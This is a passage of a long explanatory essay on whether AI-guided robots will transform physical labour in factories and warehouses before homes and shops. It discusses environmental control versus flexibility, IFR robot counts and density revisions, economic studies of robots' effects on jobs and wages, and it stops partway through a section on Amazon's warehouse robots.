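# Whether AI will change physical labour more in factories and warehouses than in homes and shops

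## The claim and the reasoning behind it

Physical labour is work that people do with their hands and bodies, such as assembling gearboxes, packing groceries, driving taxis or folding washing. Machines have been taking over parts of it for two centuries, mostly inside factories. Many roboticists and economists expect artificial intelligence to follow the same pattern. They think it will take over physical work first in factories, warehouses and packing centres, and that most of the change will stay there for some time. They expect homes, shops and streets to come later because nobody can arrange them to suit a machine.

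People in the industry make roughly this claim. Jeff Burnstein, who heads the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, told the interviewer John Koetsier in *Humanoids and manufacturing* that he expects humanoid robots "at scale in factories or warehouses" within a decade, and "probably not in our homes". Shao Tianlan, founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, expected the industry to spend its next "few hundred days" on manufacturing and logistics, where conditions are relatively controllable. He spoke at the Davos meeting covered in the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026), which lists unpredictability, poor judgement of risk and high cost as the obstacles to robots in the home.

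Both men were talking about dates. Neither said where robots would change working life more, and that is a separate matter.

### Timing and size

The timing claim is that robots do useful work in controlled settings before they do it in open ones. The size claim is that they change the economics of labour more in controlled settings. The size claim does not follow from the timing claim, as the example of an invented country shows.

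The size claim needs a unit and a date before anyone can test it. Suppose one million people work in a country's factories and warehouses, and six million in its shops, kitchens, hotels and care homes. Robots enter the factories in 2030 and take over 30% of the work there, the equivalent of 300,000 full-time jobs. They don't reach the shops and kitchens until 2040, where they take over 10% of the work, or 600,000 jobs. The timing claim would then be true, but the size claim would be false if we count jobs and true if we compare the share of work taken over. In 2035 the size claim would be true by either measure, because robots would not yet have reached the shops and kitchens.

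Automation can add jobs as well as remove them, which complicates the use of jobs as the obvious measure of change. Economists separate a displacement effect, the fall in demand for workers whose tasks a machine takes over, from a productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output grows. A factory that buys robots can end up with more staff if it wins enough new orders. Burnstein made the industry's version of this argument to Koetsier, saying that for more than three decades US unemployment has fallen whenever robot sales have risen, and risen whenever they have fallen. That is weak evidence, since an economic boom increases robot sales and also creates jobs. But automation could still raise employment in the way he suggests, so job losses can't be inferred from the number of tasks machines take over.

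Robots can change wages even where the number of jobs stays the same, including in trades that don't use robots. People who lose factory work look for other jobs, which can hold down pay in the trades they enter. Employers may also keep their staff but cut their hours. Customers may gain from lower prices, which raise what everyone's wages will buy. A robot that washes up and folds laundry in a private home may remove no job at all and still free an hour a day for the person who used to do that work unpaid. Employment statistics would not record this, so an estimate of the size of the change based only on payrolls leaves out most of what a household robot is for.

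### Kinds of setting and kinds of robot

A controlled setting is a workplace whose layout, objects and access the operator can fix in advance, such as a factory, warehouse or packing centre. An open setting is one that neither the robot's maker nor its operator can fix in advance, such as a home, a shop or a public road. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025), an annual market survey, makes a similar distinction for robots that carry goods, classing an environment as free of public traffic if only people trained to behave safely around the robot may cross its path. Where visitors or patients can wander in, the robot must be designed to anticipate unsafe behaviour. A hospital can therefore contain both kinds of setting, since patients and visitors can enter its public wards but not its supply corridors.

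The usual names for robots do not follow this division. An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine used in production. The international standard asks for a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, working in an "industrial environment", a phrase that the federation admits has no clear definition. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, such as cleaning or carrying goods, and it may do them inside a factory. It is a professional one if it needs a trained operator and a consumer one if anybody can run it. The results can surprise:

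| Machine | Setting | Place in the federation's statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a car plant | Controlled | Industrial robot |
| Wheeled robot carrying goods in a warehouse | Controlled | Professional service robot |
| Parcel-delivery robot on a pavement | Open | Professional service robot |
| Robot vacuum cleaner in a flat | Open | Consumer service robot |
| Driverless taxi | Open | None: the federation leaves it to the car industry |

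Many of the service robots sold may be in warehouses, so a rise in sales does not prove that robots are moving beyond controlled settings.

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, and its makers promise that it fits places built for people. A scripted robot repeats programmed motions rather than using what it senses to decide how to do a task. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its developers hope for transfer, meaning success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data.

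### Where the idea comes from

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would come to manage the corporation, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described two ways a designer can deal with a complex and changing environment. One is to build in mechanisms that let the machine respond flexibly, and the other is to "simplify and stabilize the environment". Langlois (2002) quotes the passage in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* and illustrates the choice with the crossing of North America. Early explorers relied on human legs, the most adaptable equipment available. The railway companies altered the terrain and laid track, after which a fast but quite inflexible machine could make the journey.

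Simon was famously rash about machine intelligence and expected computers to match human problem-solving within a decade. He was more careful about physical abilities, writing that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

Economists later turned the point into a theory of which jobs computers would take. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them down, as with steering a car through city traffic. It lists picking, sorting and repetitive assembly as routine manual tasks and predicts that machines will substantially replace people in them. It lists janitorial work and truck driving as non-routine manual tasks and predicts little change. A footnote makes an important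 exception for well-controlled environments, where engineers can often automate a manual task that seems to need adaptable eyes and hands. The reason, which the footnote credits to Simon, is that "environmental control is a substitute for flexibility".

Eleven years later, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) made that footnote its central subject. The title refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Autor describes two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody can state: environmental control, and machine learning, in which the machine infers the rules from examples. In his clearest case of environmental control, robots fit windscreens to new cars on an assembly line. Repair firms still send a technician, because removing a broken windscreen and preparing the frame for another demands more adaptability than any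 robot of the time had. The object and the job are much the same, but the factory has fixed more of the conditions beforehand.

Autor's warehouse example shows that even controlled settings contain plenty of work that is hard for robots. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built low motorised carts that drive under a rack of shelves, lift it and carry it across a level floor to a person, who takes out the goods and packs them. Autor thought no robot could replace that person at a workable cost, because the job requires object recognition and dexterity. A kind of work classed as routine in 2003 now looked non-routine in a warehouse full of unlike goods, since Kiva's engineers could standardise the floor and the racks but not the thousands of different products. As late as 2026, Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, Tye Brady, was calling the handling of objects "almost a holy grail",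 according to the World Economic Forum.

A company can also have partial control over an environment outside a factory. In 2014, Autor described how Google's experimental car compared its sensor readings with carefully hand-made maps and signalled for its human operator when the road no longer matched them. He likened the car to "a train running on invisible tracks". The maps let Google establish in advance some of what the car would meet on streets the company did not own.

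Moravec's paradox often comes up in the same discussions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to us because natural selection has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, illustrates the paradox with small household jobs such as scrubbing grease off a pan, fitting a key into its lock or turning a sock inside out.

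The paradox, if sound, explains why physical work is hard to automate anywhere, since a packer's hands are as much a product of evolution as a parent's. It doesn't explain why homes would come last. The idea that physical work is easier to automate in a factory comes from Simon. The paradox may also be unsound, because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, and leaving those out is bound to produce the pattern the paradox describes.

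### The argument step by step

One reason to expect AI to change physical labour more in factories and warehouses than in homes and shops is that robots there have to handle fewer situations. On an assembly line, each car arrives in a known position, with an empty frame of a known shape. When the plant's engineers remove a variation, nobody has to program or train the robot to deal with it.

Repetition also favours automation in factories and warehouses. Designing, installing and testing an automated process costs about the same whether it runs a hundred times or a million, and Langlois notes that mechanisation pays only when production runs are large enough. A household washes thousands of plates, but a robot maker cannot recover its costs from one household. It has to sell to many, so its robot has to work in many different kitchens.

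Errors are also supposed to matter less in factories and warehouses, which is true of injuries to bystanders but not of mistakes in general. A warehouse operator can fence a robot off so that a dropped box hurts nobody, whereas a heavy robot that falls over in a living room may land on a child. Burnstein told Koetsier that the one humanoid he knew to be in real production use in the United States, at a site of the logistics company GXO, works away from people. He doubts that insurers or regulators will accept anything else until safety standards for humanoids exist. But a fast production line is fragile, as Langlois says, and one wrong part can stop all of it. Burnstein's industrial customers want reliability above 99%, and he had heard of pilot projects with humanoids that were 20% or 50% effective.

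When something does go wrong, a factory has people who know what to do. Langlois describes maintenance workers, toolmakers and engineers as buffers who absorb irregularities before they reach the machinery. A household has to rely on whoever is at home. Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, can fill part of that gap, and the speakers at Davos expected it to remain essential. But the operator has to be paid, and their work offsets some of the labour the robot saves in the home.

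The number of hours a robot works each day may matter more than any of this. Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said at Davos that fleets of robots already move shipping containers around the clock. She said she could also supply a robot to wash dishes or fold clothes, but that it might cost half a million dollars. If that robot lasted ten years, it would cost about $137 per hour of useful work when used one hour a day, and about $7 when used twenty hours a day, ignoring power and repairs. Few homes have enough work to keep a robot busy for many hours a day. This matters less as robots get cheaper, since a $20,000 robot used one hour a day would cost about $5.50 an hour.

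Last, a warehouse manager already pays wages for the task and can compare them with the robot's price. Most families do their own housework, so they have no wages to compare. Burnstein recalls a debate in the 1990s between Joe Engelberger, often called the father of robotics, and Colin Angle of iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Engelberger believed people would pay $50,000 for a robot that cooked and cleaned, as they do for a good car. Angle thought a home robot would have to do one thing well for a few hundred dollars, and Burnstein concludes that Angle was right. However, this step separates households from businesses, which is different from separating open settings from controlled ones. Supermarkets, restaurants and taxi firms work in open settings and have large wage bills.

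### The arguments on the other side

All six steps are about timing, and none of them depends on how many people work in each kind of place. This leaves the size claim open to its main objection, that most physical jobs are outside industry. Cleaners, cooks, carers, shop assistants, drivers and builders work in places that other people walk through or that change from day to day. According to this objection, if robots take over even a modest part of that work, the total could exceed what is left to gain in factories.

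Autor's figures give this some historical support. Between 1979 and 2012, American workers without a four-year degree moved out of routine occupations and, in about equal measure, into personal care, food service, cleaning and security. His routine group includes office and sales jobs as well as production, so the figures don't measure factories alone. Still, they fit a familiar pattern in which the work that machines do well comes to employ fewer people. Farming employed 41% of the US workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000, in large part because productivity rose. Even an excellent new harvesting robot would now change few American jobs. Factories that have used robots for decades may have already gone through part of a similar decline.

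Simon had an answer to this sort of reasoning, although he was writing about offices. He argued that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and relatively more stenographers, even though the computer beats both. Applied to robots, this implies that people could go on working in homes and shops long after machines can do the work passably, as long as the machines' advantage is greater elsewhere. A large workforce in open settings means that a lot of work could change, but it is weak evidence of how much robots will change it.

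The other objection challenges the basis of the timing claim, because nobody needs to remove variety first if a robot can learn to cope with it. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, argues this in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025). Robots used to depend on a person to study a task and program the motions mathematically. Pathak says the field is now moving to "learning from experience", which lets robots take on more complex tasks in less controlled places and switch to new ones without the cost of reprogramming and retooling. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, expects that success would give consumers a robot that can do the whole range of household tasks, whereas today's household robots each do one. Both have a financial stake in the outcome, but they also acknowledged current limits. Pathak stressed how much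 continuous visual correction it takes to pick up a bottle, and Zhan warned that people can't tell from viral videos whether a robot can work in an uncontrolled environment.

Narayanan, who does not sell robots, also thinks it is "false comfort" to count on robotics being difficult. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s. Robotics could change in the same way, and its sixty-year history of robots bolted to factory floors would then be a poor guide to its future.

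Yet a robot that copes with variety is useful in a warehouse too. Learning might solve the problem of varied goods, which Kiva's engineers could not, and warehouses already have a buyer, trained staff and long running hours. Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, argued at the same conference as Pathak that adaptable humanoids will suit factory jobs much better than today's robot arms do. So better learning could widen the lead of factories and warehouses over homes and shops for some years before narrowing it. Narayanan himself expects deployment to lag far behind any breakthrough: factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo, the driverless-car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

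## Factory robots and their effect on jobs and wages

Economists know more about factory robots than about any other kind. Factories have had them since 1961, when General Motors used an arm called Unimate to unload hot castings at a plant in New Jersey. Nearly all of that experience has been with scripted robots in controlled settings. It provides the best measurements of how robots affect jobs and pay, but it is less certain how far those measurements apply to robots guided by AI.

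### Inside a welding cell

A car body shop shows how far a factory can arrange work to suit machines. This part of the plant joins pressed steel panels into a bare shell, before the car gets its paint, seats or engine. Most of the joints are spot welds. A gun with two copper tips pinches the overlapping sheets and passes a large current through them, which melts them together at that point. One car needs several thousand of these welds, and robots make nearly all of them in a modern plant.

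A robot cell is a station on the production line with one or more arms, a fixture and a fence. The fixture is a heavy steel frame that holds the panels. Locating pins pass through holes in each panel and clamps press the metal against hard stops, so every panel sits almost exactly where the last one did. Simple sensors check that the panels are present and the clamps are shut, and then a controller signals the arm to start. The arm moves to each weld point in turn, closes the gun and welds. When it has finished, the clamps open and a conveyor carries the part to the next cell. The cycle takes about a minute.

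To program the arm, a technician steers it to each weld point with a teach pendant, a handheld control panel, and records the angle of every joint. Staff at large plants usually write the program in simulation software first and correct it on the factory floor. The arm then repeats the same motions until somebody changes the program.

Very little of this needs perception. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's own posture, but nothing has to measure exactly where the panel is, because the fixture holds it in a set position. If a panel sat five millimetres to the left, the arm would weld five millimetres off target and keep going. The robot doesn't have to recognise people either, because it is fenced off and a switch on the gate stops the arm when somebody opens it.

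All this is expensive and hard to move. *40만대 로봇, 수명 다하면 어디로?*, an article on old robots by the Korean journalist 설 (2026), reports that a firm using a second-hand arm has to redo the system integration, which means fitting the arm, tools and controls to the new process. It also has to reinstall the safety fence, the control programs and the surrounding equipment. With transport and dismantling included, the total can approach the price of a new robot. Much of a factory's spending therefore goes on the cell, which suits only one job. Only a long production run can repay such a fixed cost, as Langlois argued about mechanisation in general.

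### Adding cameras and learned control

A camera can relax some of these conditions. In a common arrangement, it measures how far a part has shifted or turned, and software moves every stored position by the same amount. The factory can then use a looser and cheaper fixture. But the robot is still largely scripted, because a technician chooses its motions, and the system only works for parts it has a model of.

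Engineers use learned control for jobs where they can't store the positions in advance, such as picking loose metal brackets out of a box, because the brackets land differently every time. A depth camera takes a picture, a neural network trained on many successful and failed grasps selects a promising spot to grip, and planning software works out a path that avoids the sides of the box. If the gripper comes up empty, the system takes another picture and tries again. With a robot foundation model, the network also produces the movements, and engineers change the task by giving it new instructions or demonstrations instead of writing a new list of positions.

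The factory saves on fixtures and reprogramming, but it can no longer predict exactly what the arm will do. A learned system fails more often than a fixed program in a well-kept cell, which seldom fails, and small failure rates add up across a production line. If a car passes through 100 stations and each does its job correctly 99.9% of the time, about 90% of cars get through without a fault. At 99%, only 37% do. Burnstein's industrial customers want reliability above 99%, and a body shop would need it to be much closer to 100%.

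There is not much reason to replace a welding robot that follows a fixed script with one that uses a trained model. AI seems more useful around the production line, where people still feed parts into machines, sort them and pack them because the parts arrive in a jumble. A mistake in these tasks often wastes only a few seconds, since the robot can try again.

### Five million robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes the standard count of industrial robots each autumn. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, its latest count, reports 5 million in use worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, a rise of 11%, and the IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

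China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. The United States overtook Japan to come second, with almost 38,500, or about 6%. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and by 8% in Germany.

A few industries buy most of these machines. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electrical and electronics plants bought 96,400 of China's new robots, car plants 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together more than 70% of the total. In the United States, the car industry bought 13,500 out of 38,000, according to preliminary IFR figures (2026), although the growth came from food companies and firms outside manufacturing.

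The figure of 5 million is an estimate. According to Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, suppliers report how many robots they ship or install, and the federation adds up the last 12 years of installations for every country except Japan, which calculates its own stock. This method assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years and is then retired. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate, in which case the estimate is too low. But some of today's low-cost robots may last less than five years, which would make it too high. The estimate also ignores how much each robot is used, so one that works three shifts a day counts the same as one that stands idle most of the week.

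A bigger problem for anyone interested in AI is that the federation's total doesn't separate robots that use AI from those that don't. Under its definition, an industrial robot has to run a task program, which is a set of instructions for its motions. The definition applies regardless of whether the robot has a camera or a neural network helped choose its movements, so a welding arm from 2014 and an arm with the newest learned control each count as one robot.

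Few of the 5 million factory robots in use are likely to be guided by AI. About 1.15 million were installed in 2024 and 2025, so more than three quarters date from 2023 or earlier, when robot foundation models were still mostly laboratory projects. Some older arms use learned vision to pick up parts, but the standard jobs of welding, painting and loading machines don't need it, and most of the newer robots are probably scripted too. The size of the stock is therefore poor evidence that AI reached factories first, though it is good evidence that robots did.

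### Why South Korea's robot density fell

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, a measure that allows comparison between countries of different sizes. For 2025, the IFR (2026) ranked South Korea first with 1,066, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469, against a world average of 152. *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur*, an article in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas, also gives figures of 323 for the United States and 193 for China.

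Comparisons between years are much less safe. In April 2026 the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) had credited South Korea with 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024. Seven months later the 2025 figure was 13% lower. Earlier editions contain even stranger jumps:

| Year of the data | South Korea | China | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,012 | 470 | 162 |
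| 2024 | 1,220 | 166 | 132 |
| 2025 | 1,066 | 193 | 152 |

The fall in South Korea's robot density from 1,220 to 1,066 must come mainly from a change in the number of workers by which the federation divides, because the country's factories installed 30,000 more robots in 2025 and about as many in each of the preceding years. South Korea has roughly 400,000 industrial robots, according to 설, so the higher density would imply 3.3 million manufacturing employees and the lower one about 3.75 million. No country hires 14% more factory workers in a year, so the federation most likely replaced an old employment figure with a better one. Müller warns that employment data arrive very late, so the federation often has to use preliminary numbers or estimates and revise them later.

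China is the clearest example of how new employment data can change a country's measured robot density. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The next edition used updated labour data from China's statistics bureau and ranked it 22nd, with 166. China had about two million robots at the time, so the first figure implies only about 40 million manufacturing workers and the second around 120 million. The revision also lowered the world average. Countries can be compared within one release, but a difference between two releases may come only from new employment data.

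Robot density also doesn't show how many workers robots have replaced, because it doesn't show how many people would have had jobs without the robots. Fox Business' *More than 10% of South Korea's workforce is now robotic, survey finds* misread the country's figure of 1,012 as meaning that robots had replaced slightly more than 10% of its workers. That figure also covers only manufacturing.

### One more robot per thousand workers

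Economists measure how factory robots affect jobs and wages by comparing places or industries that took on many robots with similar ones that took on few. The best-known of these studies, *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, covers 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007.

They had robot numbers for industries but not for towns, so they had to estimate how exposed each place was. In simplified form, the calculation is:

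exposure of a place = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local employment) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If 10% of a town's workers are in car plants, and the car industry adds 20 robots per thousand workers, cars contribute 2 robots per thousand to the town's exposure. A town where most people work in insurance has almost no exposure. The employment shares come from before robot use grew, so the robots can't have altered them.

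A sales boom might lead American car makers both to buy robots and to hire more workers, which would make it hard to isolate the robots' effect on jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the growth of robots in the same industries in five European countries. An American sales boom is unlikely to explain why French or Swedish factories bought more robots, whereas better robots could explain purchases everywhere. They also checked that the places most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others before 1990, and allowed for competition from Chinese imports.

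"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by about 0.39 percentage points and its wages by about 0.77%, compared with less exposed places. The estimated effects for the whole country were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%.

About 60% of adults had jobs at the time, so 1,000 workers belong to an adult population of roughly 1,650. One extra robot therefore eliminated about six jobs in the area that received it (a fall of 0.39 percentage points in the share of adults with jobs) but only about 3.3 nationally (a fall of 0.2 points). Using the national estimate, a worker on $40,000 a year lost about $170.

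These numbers reflect both of the effects from economic theory. For example, a robot might replace three welders who each cost their employer $60,000 a year. The displacement effect is the loss of those three jobs. If the robot costs 30% less than the welders did, the company saves $54,000 a year, which goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. If they spend that money on other things and all of it ends up as wages for jobs paying $60,000 a year, it creates 0.9 of a job, which is the productivity effect. The net loss is 2.1 jobs, ignoring any work in building and maintaining the robot.

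With a much cheaper robot that saves 80%, the displacement effect is still three jobs, but the productivity effect rises to 2.4 and the net loss is only 0.6. If lower prices also bring the company many more orders, employment could grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so technologies" when they are just good enough to replace people but save little money. In their theory these are the worst kind for workers, because they bring nearly all of the displacement and hardly any of the offsetting productivity effect.

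The example also helps to explain why the local loss is larger than the national one. When the welders lose their jobs, they spend less in their town's shops and restaurants, so workers there lose jobs too. But people all over the country buy the cheaper cars, so much of the productivity effect occurs elsewhere. A comparison between towns measures the job losses but misses much of the benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model of trade between regions to include that benefit in their national estimate, so that estimate is less certain than the local one.

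The total job loss was modest for an economy the size of the United States. The country added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which comes to around 400,000 jobs at 3.3 jobs lost per robot. If the same estimate held today, and none of the 38,500 robots installed in 2025 replaced old ones, they would eliminate about 127,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of American employment. The true figure would be lower because some did replace old ones. Scripted factory robots have had a large effect on car towns, but each year's purchases make little difference to the labour market as a whole.

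### Results from other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Firms may buy robots because they are already growing, so Graetz and Michaels predicted adoption from the share of each industry's work in 1980 that robots could later do. They found that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Total hours of work did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of those hours did.

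In Germany, which has more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs made up for all of the loss and total employment did not fall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, bases this finding on social security records from 1994 to 2014 and a measure of local exposure to robots much like the American one. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots* (2017), put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot, or 275,000 over the two decades.

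German factories also adjusted mostly without layoffs. Workers already in exposed plants became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. The plants hired fewer young people, and more young people went to university instead of starting vocational training. However, the 2017 version found that robots raised productivity but not average wages, so a smaller share of income went to labour.

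The damage to workers looks much worse in China. *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), by Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang, uses a national survey that returns to the same households. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots, roughly the gap between an average place and a fairly heavily exposed one, reduced employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. People who kept their jobs worked 14% more hours. Less educated workers suffered most. Exposed workers were more likely to take technical training and to retire early, and families borrowed to keep up their spending.

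The Chinese figure of 7.5% and the American figure of 0.2 points aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that a Chinese robot does more harm. The Chinese figure is a percentage change for a large difference in exposure to robots, while the American figure is a percentage-point change for one robot per thousand workers. Both studies find harm, though, and China now installs most of the world's robots.

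By contrast, *Robots and Employment* (2024), by Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito, found that robots raised employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. The study compared industries and regions by how far the prices of the robots they used fell. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, for instance, car makers had more reason to automate than electronics firms did. Industries and regions where robot prices fell further bought more robots and also employed more people, so the productivity effect was larger than the displacement effect.

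### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Studies of individual companies tend to find that robots create jobs. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20–25% within four years and employment by about 10%. But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, who then cut staff.

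A company can truthfully report that it bought robots and hired people while its industry as a whole employs fewer. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found signs of this in France. *Competing with Robots* (2020) identifies 598 manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms were only about 1% of the French manufacturing firms in the study but had 20% of the employment. They took on more workers while their competitors lost them, and the overall association between robots and jobs was negative.

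Good business conditions can also distort studies of companies. A firm with a full order book may buy robots and hire people at the same time, without the robots causing the hiring. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues tried to separate the effect of robots from that of demand in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (2024), using French data for 1994 to 2013. In the raw figures, firms that imported robots had growing workforces. Once the researchers isolated purchases that did not depend on demand for the firm's products, they found that robots reduced employment. Burnstein's comparison of robot sales with US unemployment does not correct for demand.

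The effects of robots also depend on the country. German and Japanese manufacturers export a lot, so lower costs can win them orders from abroad, and the workers who lose out may be in another country. Both countries also make robots. German employers negotiate with works councils and can use the country's training system to move workers into new roles. An American car worker who loses a job has less protection and may live in a town where few other employers pay as well.

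A large part of the wage effect may come from the loss of well-paid jobs. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have most reason to automate jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. A welder who leaves a well-paid job at a car plant for a warehouse may find work quickly but still take a large pay cut, which a study of employment alone would miss. Their estimates cover software and other machinery as well as robots, so they do not show how much of the wage loss robots caused.

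Many of these studies rely on the IFR's figures by industry, so any error in its assumption that a robot lasts 12 years could affect their results. A region's exposure to robots also depends heavily on its car industry, which had far more robots than any other. If researchers failed to allow for other causes of decline in car-making regions, they would wrongly attribute that decline to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's checks make this error less likely but can't rule it out.

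*Robots vs. Workers* (2025), by Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic, pools 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages. Negative results seemed more likely to be published, especially for wages. After a correction for this bias, the average effect was close to zero.

The average near zero is a reason not to assume that the American result holds everywhere, but robots can still have substantial effects, because the average combines Spanish firms that grew with American towns that shrank. Even where total employment holds up, some workers lose out. *Robots and Workers* (2023), by Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen, follows employees in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2020. Production workers in routine jobs lost earnings and employment when robots arrived, while other employees gained.

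In Germany, factory robots also changed employment in services, because the new jobs appeared there. A cleaner or shop assistant may therefore feel the effects of a welding robot long before any robot enters the shop. This gives some support to the claim that AI will change physical labour more in factories and warehouses, since it adds to the changes that began in those settings. But it also shows that counting jobs only in the building where the robot stands gives the wrong answer.

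### From scripted robots to AI-guided ones

The theory of displacement and productivity effects applies to any machine that takes over a task, but the estimates of jobs lost per robot are harder to apply to new kinds of robot. They are based on fast arms that did heavy, repetitive work in large plants, often around the clock. An AI-guided arm that packs boxes at half a person's speed for two shifts does about one person's work. It would take several such arms to displace as many people as one good welding robot, so multiplying next year's sales by 3.3 jobs per robot would exaggerate the losses.

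AI-guided robots may also affect different employers. Robots that follow a fixed script need long production runs, so they suit car makers but not a workshop that makes forty kinds of bracket. The International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming and integration to lower the cost of installing robots and bring in new groups of customers. If that happens, more of the displaced workers will be packers, sorters and machine loaders in smaller firms. Few existing studies could observe much robot use in such firms.

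Either the displacement effect or the productivity effect could prove larger. Early AI-guided robots may be "so-so technologies", barely cheaper than the people they replace once the buyer has paid for supervision and for correcting mistakes. As the robots improve, the savings and the productivity effect should grow, but better robots can also take over more tasks and displace the workers who do them.

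*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about AI in factories, using US Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI in production invested more in industrial robots and shed workers, and their productivity and profits fell at first. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew more strongly later, provided they survived. This looks like the early stage of a difficult reorganisation, in which the displacement effect comes before the productivity effect. However, industrial AI includes software that inspects products or predicts breakdowns, so the study is not a test of AI-guided robot arms.

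Another study from 2025 suggests that AI's main effect so far may have been outside factories. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, compares American commuting zones from 2000 to 2020, measuring exposure to AI by the growth of AI-related occupations. More exposed zones lost employment, and the effect came more through services than manufacturing. Most of that AI was software rather than robots, so the study is limited as evidence about physical labour.

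The speed of installation may be the most important difference. German plants had twenty years to adjust, and they could do much of it by hiring fewer young people as older workers retired. Installation was slow partly because every new cell needed its own fixtures, fences and weeks of engineering. If learned control removes much of that work, a factory could install robots faster than its employees reach retirement, and the same number of robots would then cause more layoffs.

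## Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has built up a fleet of more than a million robots since buying Kiva Systems in 2012, and it has over 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Most of the robots carry things. Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that only a few thousand are arms that can grasp a product or a parcel, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

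The International Federation of Robotics counts robots that carry goods as service robots, so its total of five million excludes most of Amazon's fleet. The size of the fleet is also a poor guide to Amazon's use of AI, because a cart that follows markers on a floor needs much less AI than an arm that pulls a paperback out of a crowded shelf.

### From the shelf to the van

A paperback arrives at an Amazon warehouse by truck before a customer orders it. At the company's site in Kent, Washington, which Supply Chain Dive toured in August 2026, employees unload the trucks onto a conveyor belt.

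An employee then has to stow the book, which means putting it into storage. Amazon keeps its stock in pods, four-sided fabric bookcases with compartments about a foot square. The employee takes the book out of a plastic crate, finds a compartment with some room and pushes it in, perhaps between a phone case and a bag of socks. Amazon mixes products like this to save space and spread copies of the same item around the building. Its workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year, according to *Stow*, a paper from Amazon Robotics (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025).

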